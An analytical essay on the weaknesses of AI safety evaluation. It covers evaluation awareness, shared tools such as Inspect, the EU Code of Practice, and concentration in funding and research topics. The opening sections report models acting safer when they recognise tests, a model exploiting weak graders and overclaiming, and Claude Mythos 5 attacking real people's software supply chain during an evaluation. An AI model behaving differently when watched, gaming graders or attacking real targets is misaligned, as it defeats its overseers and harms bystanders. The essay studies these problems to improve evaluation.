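Several experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models look safer. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models misbehaved more when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested, as *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) recounts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task on which models often cheat, telling them it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

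OpenAI found the opposite pattern in its own models. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Stating only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the test's correct objective raised success rates substantially, and stating a wrong one lowered them. This may help explain peralice's result too, since the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

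A model that wrongly assumes it is in a simulation can also do real damage. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.

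Newer models behaved better in these reruns, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Evaluators face the same question whenever a score improves. Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted its tests could reveal much about the model's alignment without substantial further work, and declined to give a formal assessment. Evaluators often depend on a model's visible reasoning to notice such awareness, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

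### Why similar tests fail together

A model can recognise a test only by its features, such as stock phrasing or an unusually simple workplace. If many tests share a feature that a model has learned to associate with testing, the model may recognise all of them, including tests it has never seen. Most of the agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed share one such feature, a simplified and isolated environment.

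Adding evaluators who use the same style of test would help very little, because their tests could all fail for the same reason. Unrelated styles would help more, but a model that is good at spotting one kind of test is probably good at spotting others. Variety in style may therefore protect evaluators less as models improve.

Some early evidence suggests that a model can do well on one family of tests without improving elsewhere. When peralice's group ran Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks with deliberate opportunities to cheat, the model took those opportunities about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary coding task whose scoring had accidental flaws. peralice judged that, apart from the recognisable traps, Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. An evaluator who relied on the traps would have thought it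 much more honest than Opus 5.5. It isn't clear from the results whether Fable 5.2 recognised the traps or had simply learned from similar ones in training, but either could mislead everyone who uses tests of that kind.

Shared software could have the same effect. To make its alignment tests more realistic, AISI built a tool that imitates real deployment. The tool runs on top of Petri, the software that Anthropic uses for its simulated conversations. The added realism should make the tests harder to recognise. But if Petri leaves a telltale sign in a conversation, the sign could appear in both organisations' tests, though nobody has shown that this happens.

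Evaluators can reduce the risk by gathering evidence with several dissimilar methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring of models during training and use, and audits in which testers look for failures. If a model recognised every fixed test, monitoring might still detect problems in ordinary use, but only after the model had been deployed.

### A crash test that cars had not prepared for

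Car makers have been adapting to common safety tests for much longer. From 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, crashed cars into a barrier that covered 40% of their front. By 2012 nearly every new model earned the top rating, "good". But the IIHS had studied real crashes of cars with that rating and found that in nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that caused serious injury or death, only a small part of the front was hit, as when the corner of a car hits a tree.

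In 2012 the IIHS therefore introduced the small-overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. Much of the force bypasses the main beams, which absorb it in the older test, and goes into the front wheel and the cabin. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, only two were rated good, while one was rated acceptable, four marginal and four poor. One of the two rated good was a Volvo, and Volvo had been running a similar test of its own since the late 1980s.

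Manufacturers strengthened their cabins, added structures near the corners of the car to take the force, and extended the side airbags. By 2016 they had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. Adapting to the test therefore gave drivers better protection.

The IIHS then ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side, and two had visibly different structures on the two sides. The IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017. It had found the original gap by comparing its ratings with records of real crashes, but AI evaluators have few records of the rare, severe harms they most want to prevent.

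## How a shared method becomes hard to replace

When the IIHS found a gap in its crash tests, it added a new test. Evaluators who share a method may find change harder, because anyone who switches alone loses the benefits of using the same method as everyone else. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in technologies such as keyboards and video recorders. Their models show how a field can get stuck with an inferior method, and some of the necessary conditions hold in AI safety evaluation. So far, though, evaluators have replaced tests and tools fairly easily. The list of harms they test for would probably be the hardest thing to change.

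### How a few early users can decide the outcome

Some technologies improve as more people use them, which economists call increasing returns. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that when such technologies compete, chance events can lock an economy into the worse one. In Arthur's model, this can happen even though people choose one at a time and each picks whatever is best for them at that moment.

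Suppose evaluators are choosing between two methods, A and B. Companies initially prefer A and government institutes prefer B, but each method becomes more valuable as other evaluators adopt it.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| To a company | 10, plus 1 per existing user | 7, plus 1.5 per existing user |
| To an institute | 7, plus 1 per existing user | 10, plus 1.5 per existing user |

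If the first four evaluators to choose are all companies, they all pick A. An institute that chooses next would get 11 from A and only 10 from B, so it picks A too. Every new user makes A more attractive, so no one ever adopts B. Once A has 20 users, it is worth 30 to a company and 27 to an institute. If all 20 had chosen B, it would have been worth 37 to a company and 40 to an institute.

Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of evaluators using methods A and B. Institutes stop choosing B once n_A − 1.5n_B is more than 3, and companies stop choosing A once 1.5n_B − n_A is more than 3. If each new evaluator is equally likely to be a company or an institute and breaks ties in favour of its natural preference, everyone ends up using A about 23% of the time, even though B is better for both groups once a method has more than six users.

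Leaving A is difficult after that. With 20 evaluators on A, the first company to move to B would see its payoff drop from 30 to 7, and the first institute from 27 to 10. An institute would gain by moving only if at least 12 evaluators moved together, and a company only if at least 16 did. A subsidy for B would have to be large to work, and the amount needed would grow with each new user of A.

An earlier version of the model, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), also covers technologies that become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive once people have built dams on the best sites. Users then move towards the less popular technology, so two competing technologies end up sharing the market. They can also share it if the benefits of extra users eventually level off. The model therefore predicts lock-in for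 evaluation only if a method keeps becoming more valuable as evaluators adopt it.

### Apollo's switch to Inspect

*Apollo is adopting Inspect*, by Apollo Research, gives the most detailed account of such a choice. Apollo had spent about a year developing its own evaluation framework and had run tens of thousands of test samples on it. After trying UK AISI's Inspect for three months, it decided to retire its own framework and build all new evaluations on Inspect.

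Apollo expected that moving its existing tests to Inspect might take weeks and introduce new bugs. Apollo would also lose some control over the design. Type safety, a way of catching certain programming errors early, was a priority in Apollo's own software but not in Inspect. New features might take longer to arrive, because another organisation's developers would decide what to build first.

Several of the benefits match the increasing returns in the model. Apollo Research had found it painful to convert its tests to the software its partners used, and each partner that adopts Inspect removes the need for another conversion. Users can also pool their work on common problems, such as isolating an AI agent's code from other systems. Apollo expected Inspect to gain features that Apollo would have needed months to build alone. Apollo also speculated that staff who know the same framework might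 find it easier to compare code and discuss methods.

Apollo also called Inspect a "Schelling point", meaning an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it, and encouraged more developers to join because the benefits would compound. Arthur found that expecting others to choose an option can make lock-in worse.

Other organisations have built tools on top of Inspect. UK AISI lists several, including Anthropic's Petri and a tool from Transluce that summarises and searches transcripts. Evaluators who left Inspect would have to replace or adapt any of these tools they relied on. But the tools also show that users who want something different can often add it to Inspect without leaving.

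Apollo Research abandoned software it had invested in, so past investment alone doesn't stop an evaluator from switching. However, it moved from a framework with one user to a framework with many, which is the easy direction in Arthur's model. A better test of lock-in would be an evaluator who wanted to leave Inspect for a better framework that hardly anyone used. The benefits of joining may also level off as a framework gains users. Apollo praised Inspect's developers for often answering complex questions within hours and adding many features by the next morning, but no team can do that for an unlimited number of users.

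The need to retrain staff probably does little to keep an organization from switching frameworks. Apollo built and ran evaluations at scale within its three-month trial, so experienced engineers can apparently learn a new framework in a few months at most.

### The value of old scores

A benchmark can become more useful as scores accumulate, because evaluators can compare a new model with older ones. The forum post *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* gives a good reason to make such comparisons on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tests how ethically a model behaves in text-based games. The post argues that new models are usually at least as capable as their predecessors but could well be less ethical, and that the benchmark could give early warning of a decline in ethical behavior.

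The same record of scores could keep evaluators using a test after it has stopped working, for example because newer models recognise it. But evaluators who switched could keep some comparison with earlier results by running the old and new tests side by side for a while, or by running the new test on older models. The second option is easy with open-weight models, which anyone can keep, and harder with models that a company has withdrawn.

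### What the rules require

A method would be much harder to replace if the law required it. The most important rules so far are in the EU's AI Act. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), published by interface, describes them as the world's first binding requirements for safety evaluations. Companies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply.

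The Code doesn't prescribe any benchmark or software. Its safety chapter requires evaluations that are at least "state of the art" and gives examples such as question sets, red-teaming, simulations, and studies of how much a model helps people. Companies must also do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The Code describes best practice as whatever developers of the most advanced models accept as working best, and the state of the art as going beyond that. A company that kept an outdated test because everyone else used it could therefore be breaking its commitments. The Code also says that a more efficient method deserves wider adoption if a company can show that it makes models at least as safe.

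The rule on elicitation is similarly flexible. Companies must get at least as much out of a model as people who might misuse it could, but they can choose how. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compares eight companies' practice with this rule and records techniques such as flexible token limits in hacking tests.

This flexibility has a weakness. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code explains what makes a practice state of the art, who should help decide, or how to settle competing claims. A company that wants to avoid an argument with regulators may therefore copy its competitors.

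The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found that most of the measures in a draft of the Code already had precedents in at least five companies' documents. Companies' safety policies can in turn borrow from the Code. A sample policy from METR (2025) repeats the Code's requirements for state-of-the-art elicitation and open-ended testing, so a company that adopted the policy could still change its tests.

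One exemption in the Code gives companies a reason to keep their current tests. A company can skip some requirements, including evaluation by outsiders, if it shows that a new model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher than the earlier one on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from negligible differences. Adding a benchmark can therefore only make the exemption harder to get. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks for this comparison too, which should limit the problem if regulators enforce the requirement.

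The Code's strictest requirements concern which harms to assess. Every company that signs must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights. A company can replace its hacking test when it finds a better one, but it must keep assessing cyberattacks.

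Voluntary standards fix less, since neither NIST AI 800-2 nor the Network's guidance requires particular tests.

Credit ratings show how an assessment can become hard to avoid once regulators depend on it. From 1975, US brokers' capital requirements depended partly on ratings from a few approved agencies. Regulators later wrote ratings into rules for money-market funds and banks, so many investors needed the ratings even if they doubted them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top rating to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed.

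In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act told US federal agencies to remove reliance on credit ratings from their rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission was still removing references to ratings in 2023. The EU's Code is less risky because it doesn't rely on the verdicts of a few named firms. But if a future law required a particular safety test, governments might need years to remove it, even after it had failed publicly.

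### How benchmarks narrowed machine learning

A shared measure can also entrench whatever does well on it. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this effect through the history of AI research, using interviews, archives and estimates of the number of papers on each method.

In the mid-1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a small budget for speech recognition, which had disappointed its backers before. Allen Sears, a programme manager, proposed a contest to transcribe unfamiliar recordings, with the grant going to the team whose program was most accurate. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat one based on rules. Five more teams entered the next year, and the statistical approach won decisively. Some linguists had dismissed this approach as "dumb engineering", so the shared benchmark initially helped an unpopular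 method succeed.

Over the next two decades, researchers developed several competing kinds of machine learning. Then in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its design was nearly identical to that of a 1989 network, but graphics chips let its developers train 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000. From 2013, research on deep learning, which uses large neural networks, grew very rapidly. Research on other methods stayed roughly level, so its share of the field shrank.

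Koch and Peterson attribute part of this to benchmarks. If researchers earn recognition mainly by beating the best score, their safest choice is to make a small improvement to the leading method. But deep learning also benefited from better chips, larger datasets and technology companies' money, so it might have taken over without benchmarks. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related paper, adds that deep learning's opacity made it harder to judge research in other ways. Deep learning's success therefore made researchers more dependent on the benchmarks that favoured it.

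The field may not have chosen badly. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls the deep learning revolution a triumph for benchmarking, and Koch and Peterson agree that the narrow approach was extremely productive, though they regret that researchers gave less attention to methods that were easier to explain or needed less data and electricity. Safety evaluators might similarly neglect methods that don't produce a simple score, such as studying a model's internal workings, if officials mostly wanted numbers they could compare. Such methods could sometimes find dangers that benchmarks miss.

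### Is the field stuck with anything worse?

Economists disagree about how often people get stuck with a bad technology. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, point out that an early choice can have lasting effects without doing harm. People may also regret a choice when nobody could have known better at the time. To prove that a market has failed, critics must show that people could have recognised a better option and feasibly adopted it, but didn't. Liebowitz and Margolis think such a failure requires "very restrictive conditions".

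The 20 evaluators in the example could avoid the mistake if they knew the values in the table and how many users to expect. Each would see that B was better for all of them and that the others could see it too. An owner of B could also pay the first users to adopt it. With ten companies and ten institutes, B would be worth 200 more in total than A, so the owner could offer a generous subsidy and recover it later by charging for B.

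Liebowitz and Margolis apply their argument to the contest between two video recorder formats, VHS and Sony's Betamax. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. When VHS went on sale there in 1977, it could record for four hours, compared with Betamax's two, and it was outselling Betamax within months. Buyers benefited from owning the same format as other people, but Sony's early lead didn't protect it from a product that buyers preferred. This history counts against the popular story that VHS won by luck even though Betamax was better.

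The argument is weaker for safety evaluation because Inspect is free, so the owner of a better framework would struggle to recover the cost of winning users over. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) also limited their conclusion to private markets, where they found no empirical support for claims of harmful lock-in, and said that less was known about other settings. But the argument is also stronger in one way, because the Network's ten members meet regularly and could agree to change methods together far more easily than millions of video recorder owners could.

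So far, evaluators have mostly abandoned methods that stopped working. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it, and researchers keep producing new agent-safety benchmarks. Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation framework, is open source, so evaluators who disliked UK AISI's decisions could develop their own version.

Rapid turnover in benchmarks isn't always healthy. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks developers highlight serve more as "flexible narrative devices" that help to market a model than as standard measures. A company that is free to change benchmarks can drop one that makes its model look bad.

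Evaluators can also keep changing benchmarks without changing their approach, since most agent-safety benchmarks use similarly simplified environments. They may stick with these environments because they are cheaper to build than realistic ones, regardless of what anyone else uses, so this isn't necessarily lock-in. To show lock-in, we would need evidence that evaluators would switch to realistic environments if others did too.

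### Which layers are hardest to leave?

Some of the six layers at which evaluators can be alike would be harder to change than others. The ratings below are judgements based on limited evidence.

| Layer | How hard to leave | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Moderately hard | Inspect is free and extensible, but evaluators who left would lose easy access to shared tests and tools. |
| Tasks | Fairly easy | There are many alternatives, and evaluators can often run new tests on older models. |
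| Judges | Fairly easy | Evaluators can rescore saved transcripts with a new judge, though they must check it against experts first. |
| Elicitation | Easy | Neither the Network's guidance nor the EU's Code requires particular prompts or tools. |
| Ideas about which harms matter | Hard | The EU's Code makes four kinds of harm compulsory, and government institutes have their own official priorities. |
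| People and money | Hard | Expertise takes years to build, and outside testers depend on a few companies for access. |

Software is the most widely shared of these layers, but it may not be the most worrying. Evaluators can usually tell when software is failing, because tests crash or transcripts look wrong, and can then repair or replace it. Models used as judges are also easy to replace, and evaluators sometimes have to replace one because the company that provides it has withdrawn it.

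A harm missing from the list evaluators test for doesn't produce a bad score or a suspicious transcript, so they may not discover the omission until the harm occurs. Staff expertise also makes the list harder to change. An institute that has spent years hiring biologists and security specialists can quickly replace the tests they run, but it would need different people to test for an unfamiliar harm.

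## What steers safety researchers towards the same questions

Evaluators usually test for harms that researchers have already described. If most researchers work on the same few problems, institutes with separate software and questions can still miss the same danger. Funders, training programmes, official lists of priorities, access to models and ease of measurement push researchers towards common topics. Papers at the main conferences cluster around a few topics, but it is less clear that safety researchers think alike. The experts who have been asked disagree about a good deal.

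### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor to AI safety. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest, it usually finds projects through its own research instead of waiting for applications. Its staff's ideas about which problems matter therefore influence what gets funded before anyone writes a proposal.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
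|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million (72%) | $1 billion (56%) |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million (11%) | $350 million (20%) |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million (14%) |
| Macroscopic | $30 million (5%) | $100 million (6%) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million (6%) | $30 million (2%) |
| Others in the digest | about $29 million (5%) | about $50 million (3%) |

The amounts are often guesses from public information, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another. The digest also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and what governments spend on their institutes. Coefficient Giving's share of all spending on safety research is therefore lower than its share of donations, but the digest can't show by how much.

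Coefficient Giving's dominance looks smaller when measured by number of grants instead of dollars. It made 226 grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million each. Manifund, a platform where independent "regrantors" choose the projects, made 234 grants averaging about $26,000 each. Someone with an unusual idea can seek funding elsewhere, but a grant of Manifund's average size might pay one researcher for a few months, while the average Coefficient Giving grant could support a team.

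Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* says that new donors could support areas and organisations that Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main source of money, is not well placed to fund. It adds that Coefficient Giving can typically recommend projects to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal safety grants. If so, some good research lacks money because it doesn't suit one donor. However, the post is an appeal for more donors, so Coefficient Giving had a reason to make the neglected projects sound attractive.

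Some organisations depend more than others on the largest donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists three grants from Coefficient Giving in 2026, totalling about $26 million. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, raised more than $30 million in 2025 from a wider group of funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and a fund backed by the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum.

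The other donors are forecast to give a total of about $780 million in 2026, up from $154 million. That should make it easier to fund work that Coefficient Giving doesn't favour. But much of the increase would come from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. An OpenAI co-founder runs the foundation's work in this area. Its interests include biosecurity and cybersecurity, which evaluators already emphasise, but also AI's effects on young people, which evaluators mostly don't emphasise.

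A dominant donor could still pay for competing approaches, so these shares don't prove that funding has made research uniform. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht argues that funding did make policy groups uniform, because a few funders with similar ideas of what makes a good organisation decided which groups to start, and the groups then copied whatever had worked elsewhere. Leicht treats this as a side effect of an initially sound strategy, and offers no measurements. Technical researchers may also be less alike than policy groups, since an experiment can prove an unfashionable idea right.

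### Training and access

Leicht also blames the small number of recruitment routes, mainly leading English-speaking universities, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and a few research institutes. Fellowships can have a similar effect. A newcomer joins an experienced researcher's project, learns which questions that researcher takes seriously, and later applies for jobs with people who share that view. At least two programmes, Refine and PIBBSS, have looked for people from a broader range of backgrounds and had some trouble finding them.

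Training and funding can reinforce each other. BlueDot Impact, which has trained people for AI safety work since 2022, started making grants in 2026, mostly to individuals and new projects. Coefficient Giving is one of its donors. A student could therefore take a BlueDot course, win a first grant from BlueDot and then apply to Coefficient Giving, without having to persuade anyone outside these two organisations.

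Some research also needs a company's permission. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that make other models safer. Most of the experiments used small models that anyone can download, but one used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Chen was in Anthropic's fellowship programme and Kirchner works at Anthropic. An outsider could repeat the experiments on small models but not the one on Claude.

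Outsiders can study open-weight models instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these are three to 12 months behind the best closed models. That gap is small enough for many questions, but some problems, such as evaluation awareness, may show up first in the newest systems. Companies then decide who can study those problems early, and they have good reasons to restrict access, since an unfinished model may lack safeguards.

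### Agreed priorities

Researchers and governments have tried to agree on what the field should study. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss a draft list of research priorities. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025), covers three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It leaves out research on AI policy, though it says that technical solutions alone won't make AI safe.

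The agreement was less independent than the broad participation makes it look. The organisers based their draft on the *International AI Safety Report*, which is chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 33 governments, and on 13 other sets of priorities. Five of those came from the UK institute, NIST, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Bengio was also on the committee that prepared the draft. People from several of these organisations then commented on a list that partly reflected their own earlier work.

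The organisers also set out to record points of broad agreement. This is a sensible way to find work that nearly everyone considers useful, but an idea that only a few people support will probably be dropped after several rounds of comments, even if it is right. The harm would be small if funders treated the resulting list as a minimum and kept some money for other work, but larger if they treated it as complete.

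The list changed in the second edition, published in July 2026. "Societal resilience", which means preparing society for misuse and failures that nobody prevented, became a fourth main area instead of a subsection. The new edition gives more attention to AI agents and to models that resist oversight. Its summary for policymakers also covers child safety and chatbots' effects on mental health, which go beyond the weapons and hacking risks that dominate many evaluations. The writers hope it will inform research funding.

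The leadership changed less. All eight members of the 2025 planning committee sit on the 2026 committee, along with six new members, including one from the Frontier Model Forum. This gives the project continuity, but a second consensus from many of the same people is weaker confirmation than one from a new group.

Silva and Oduro (2026) note in *Whose Safety?* that the latest *International AI Safety Report* considers malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Companies' safety policies are narrower and mostly concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva and Oduro mention two exceptions: NVIDIA includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere includes harm from ordinary use. Safety policies determine when a company must act, so they also affect which tests its staff have a reason to develop.

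### What is easy to measure

A researcher who works on a problem with a good benchmark can show within days whether a new method helps, and reviewers and funders can understand the result without following every detail. Without a benchmark, the researcher may have to spend a year creating one and then persuade others that it measures the right thing.

Chen and colleagues' experiments show how strongly the availability of benchmarks can affect the choice of problem. The researchers picked ten well-known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), partly because public benchmarks already existed. Each team of AI agents needed three to five benchmarks to measure its progress. When the researchers used only one, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have nothing to work towards if a failure is so new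 or rare that nobody has built a test for it.

Cheap AI labour could widen this gap. In the study, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while human researchers were paid $150 an hour. The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced people on the same benchmarks, although the people had at most eight hours each and no chance to revise their ideas. If labs can buy that much progress on measurable problems, they may assign fewer people to the rest. They could also free people to work on problems that agents can't handle.

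Published safety research relies heavily on automated metrics. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of 2,182 safety papers from ten leading conferences used them, compared with 69% of papers on AI ethics. About 1% of the safety papers studied people, and fewer than 1% audited a system or drew on one in real use.

Measurability explains only part of this. Nearly all the safety papers appeared at machine-learning and language-processing conferences, where reviewers expect automatic scores on almost any subject, while a third of the ethics papers appeared at specialist ethics conferences. Some questions also suit automatic scoring better than others. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a prompt gets round a safeguard can run it thousands of times.

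### AI research tools

If researchers increasingly use AI to choose and carry out projects, they could converge on the same work. The best evidence comes from the natural sciences. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six fields, including biology and physics, for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later accepted. They trained a language model to identify the roughly 311,000 papers that used AI methods.

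Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of subjects than the others. Hao and colleagues measured this by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and comparing how widely samples of the points spread. Papers that cited the same AI study also cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI study, which suggests that they built less on one another's work.

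The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. It doesn't mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that amount, since fewer than 1% of the papers used AI. Hao and colleagues also can't show that AI caused the difference. They found that scientists used AI more where data was plentiful, while a topic's funding priority made almost no difference. A ready-made benchmark may attract safety researchers as a large dataset does, though this is only an analogy.

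*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favourable, linking the use of AI to papers that are more cited and more novel on two separate measures. This is compatible with a narrowing of research overall, because each paper might combine ideas in a new way while the papers together cover fewer areas.

Different AI models may also suggest similar ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

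That comparison exaggerates the effect, because any two answers to the same request have something in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7 for similarity, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the answers compared it to a river. But the rest contained dozens of other comparisons, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

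Unlike Hao and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues studied AI safety research. Their agents often settled on one approach. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the research literature, which favours those methods. All the agents working on a failure also read the same survey of that literature and saw each other's results.

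This convergence did no obvious damage. Teams that explored more widely didn't get better results, and agents sometimes changed method when another worked better. The agents' ideas weren't especially conventional either. An AI judge gave the winning method for sycophancy 39 points for novelty, compared with 36 for the human ideas. When the researchers made the agents reject unoriginal proposals, the novelty score rose to 64, but the new method did worse in simulated conversations. The same change produced a much better method for power seeking. But people had chosen the ten problems, so the experiment can't show whether AI agents would choose the same questions if they could choose freely.

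### How concentrated is the research?

Silva and Oduro provide the most detailed recent count of AI safety papers by topic. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, pick out those mainly or substantially about AI safety, and assign each of those to one of 19 topics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025.

| Topic | Papers | Share |
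|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work internally) | 761 | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 6% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 6% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising very capable AI) | 113 | 5% |
| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 91 | 4% |
| The other 12 topics | 146 | 7% |

Three topics account for 72% of the papers. Only 28 papers (1.3%) were about scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk or keeping control of a model that may be working against its users, although these topics are central to the public case for AI safety.

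One way to summarise such a table is to ask how many equally popular topics would be just as concentrated. If sᵢ is the share of papers on topic i, the answer is

N = 1 / Σsᵢ².

For the safety papers, N is about 4.9, so the 19 topics are about as concentrated as five topics of equal size. Silva and Oduro sorted the ethics papers into 20 topics, for which N is about 7.3. Ethics research was therefore less concentrated than safety research, though its three largest topics still accounted for 60% of the papers.

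These figures depend on how topics are divided. Interpretability covers many kinds of work, and if Silva and Oduro had split it into five equal topics, N for safety would have been 9.4. *Brainrot* (2026), which divides topics differently, counts more than 2,000 safety papers at leading conferences in 2025, up from about 600 in 2022, with "information hazards" as the largest topic. Both counts show the field growing quickly, but they differ on what most of it is about.

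Conference papers also underrepresent work on some topics. Silva and Oduro found 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, yet government institutes and companies run these evaluations routinely and publish the results as reports or blog posts. Researchers may keep work on biological weapons private to avoid helping anyone build one. The table is better evidence of what academics get published than of what the whole field does.

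### The gap between safety and ethics

Harms such as discrimination may get little attention from safety researchers because another group of researchers studies them. Silva and Oduro found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro's definitions put most research on social bias under ethics, which explains part of the difference. To address this, they also checked 254 papers about race, regardless of category, and found that only three described the harm in the language of safety.

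The division between safety and ethics research matters when a safety measure causes harm. Silva and Oduro list several papers showing that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models safer, put speakers of African American English at a disadvantage. All of these papers described this as an ethics problem. An evaluator who read only safety research could test whether a filter blocks dangerous requests without checking whether it also blocks harmless language from some groups of speakers.

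Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research. They classified 6,442 papers by their keywords and reported that 83% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. If the specialists in each field had chosen co-authors at random, the figure would have been about 51%.

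The 83% figure seems to leave out many of the people who connect the fields. Roytburg and Miller give separate figures for safety specialists (73.5%) and ethics specialists (68.2%), which combine to give 83.1% only if the calculation excludes authors who work on both, and these made up 51% of authors in the network. They warn that the connection between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics specialists. The figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of that dependence comes from the general shape of the network.

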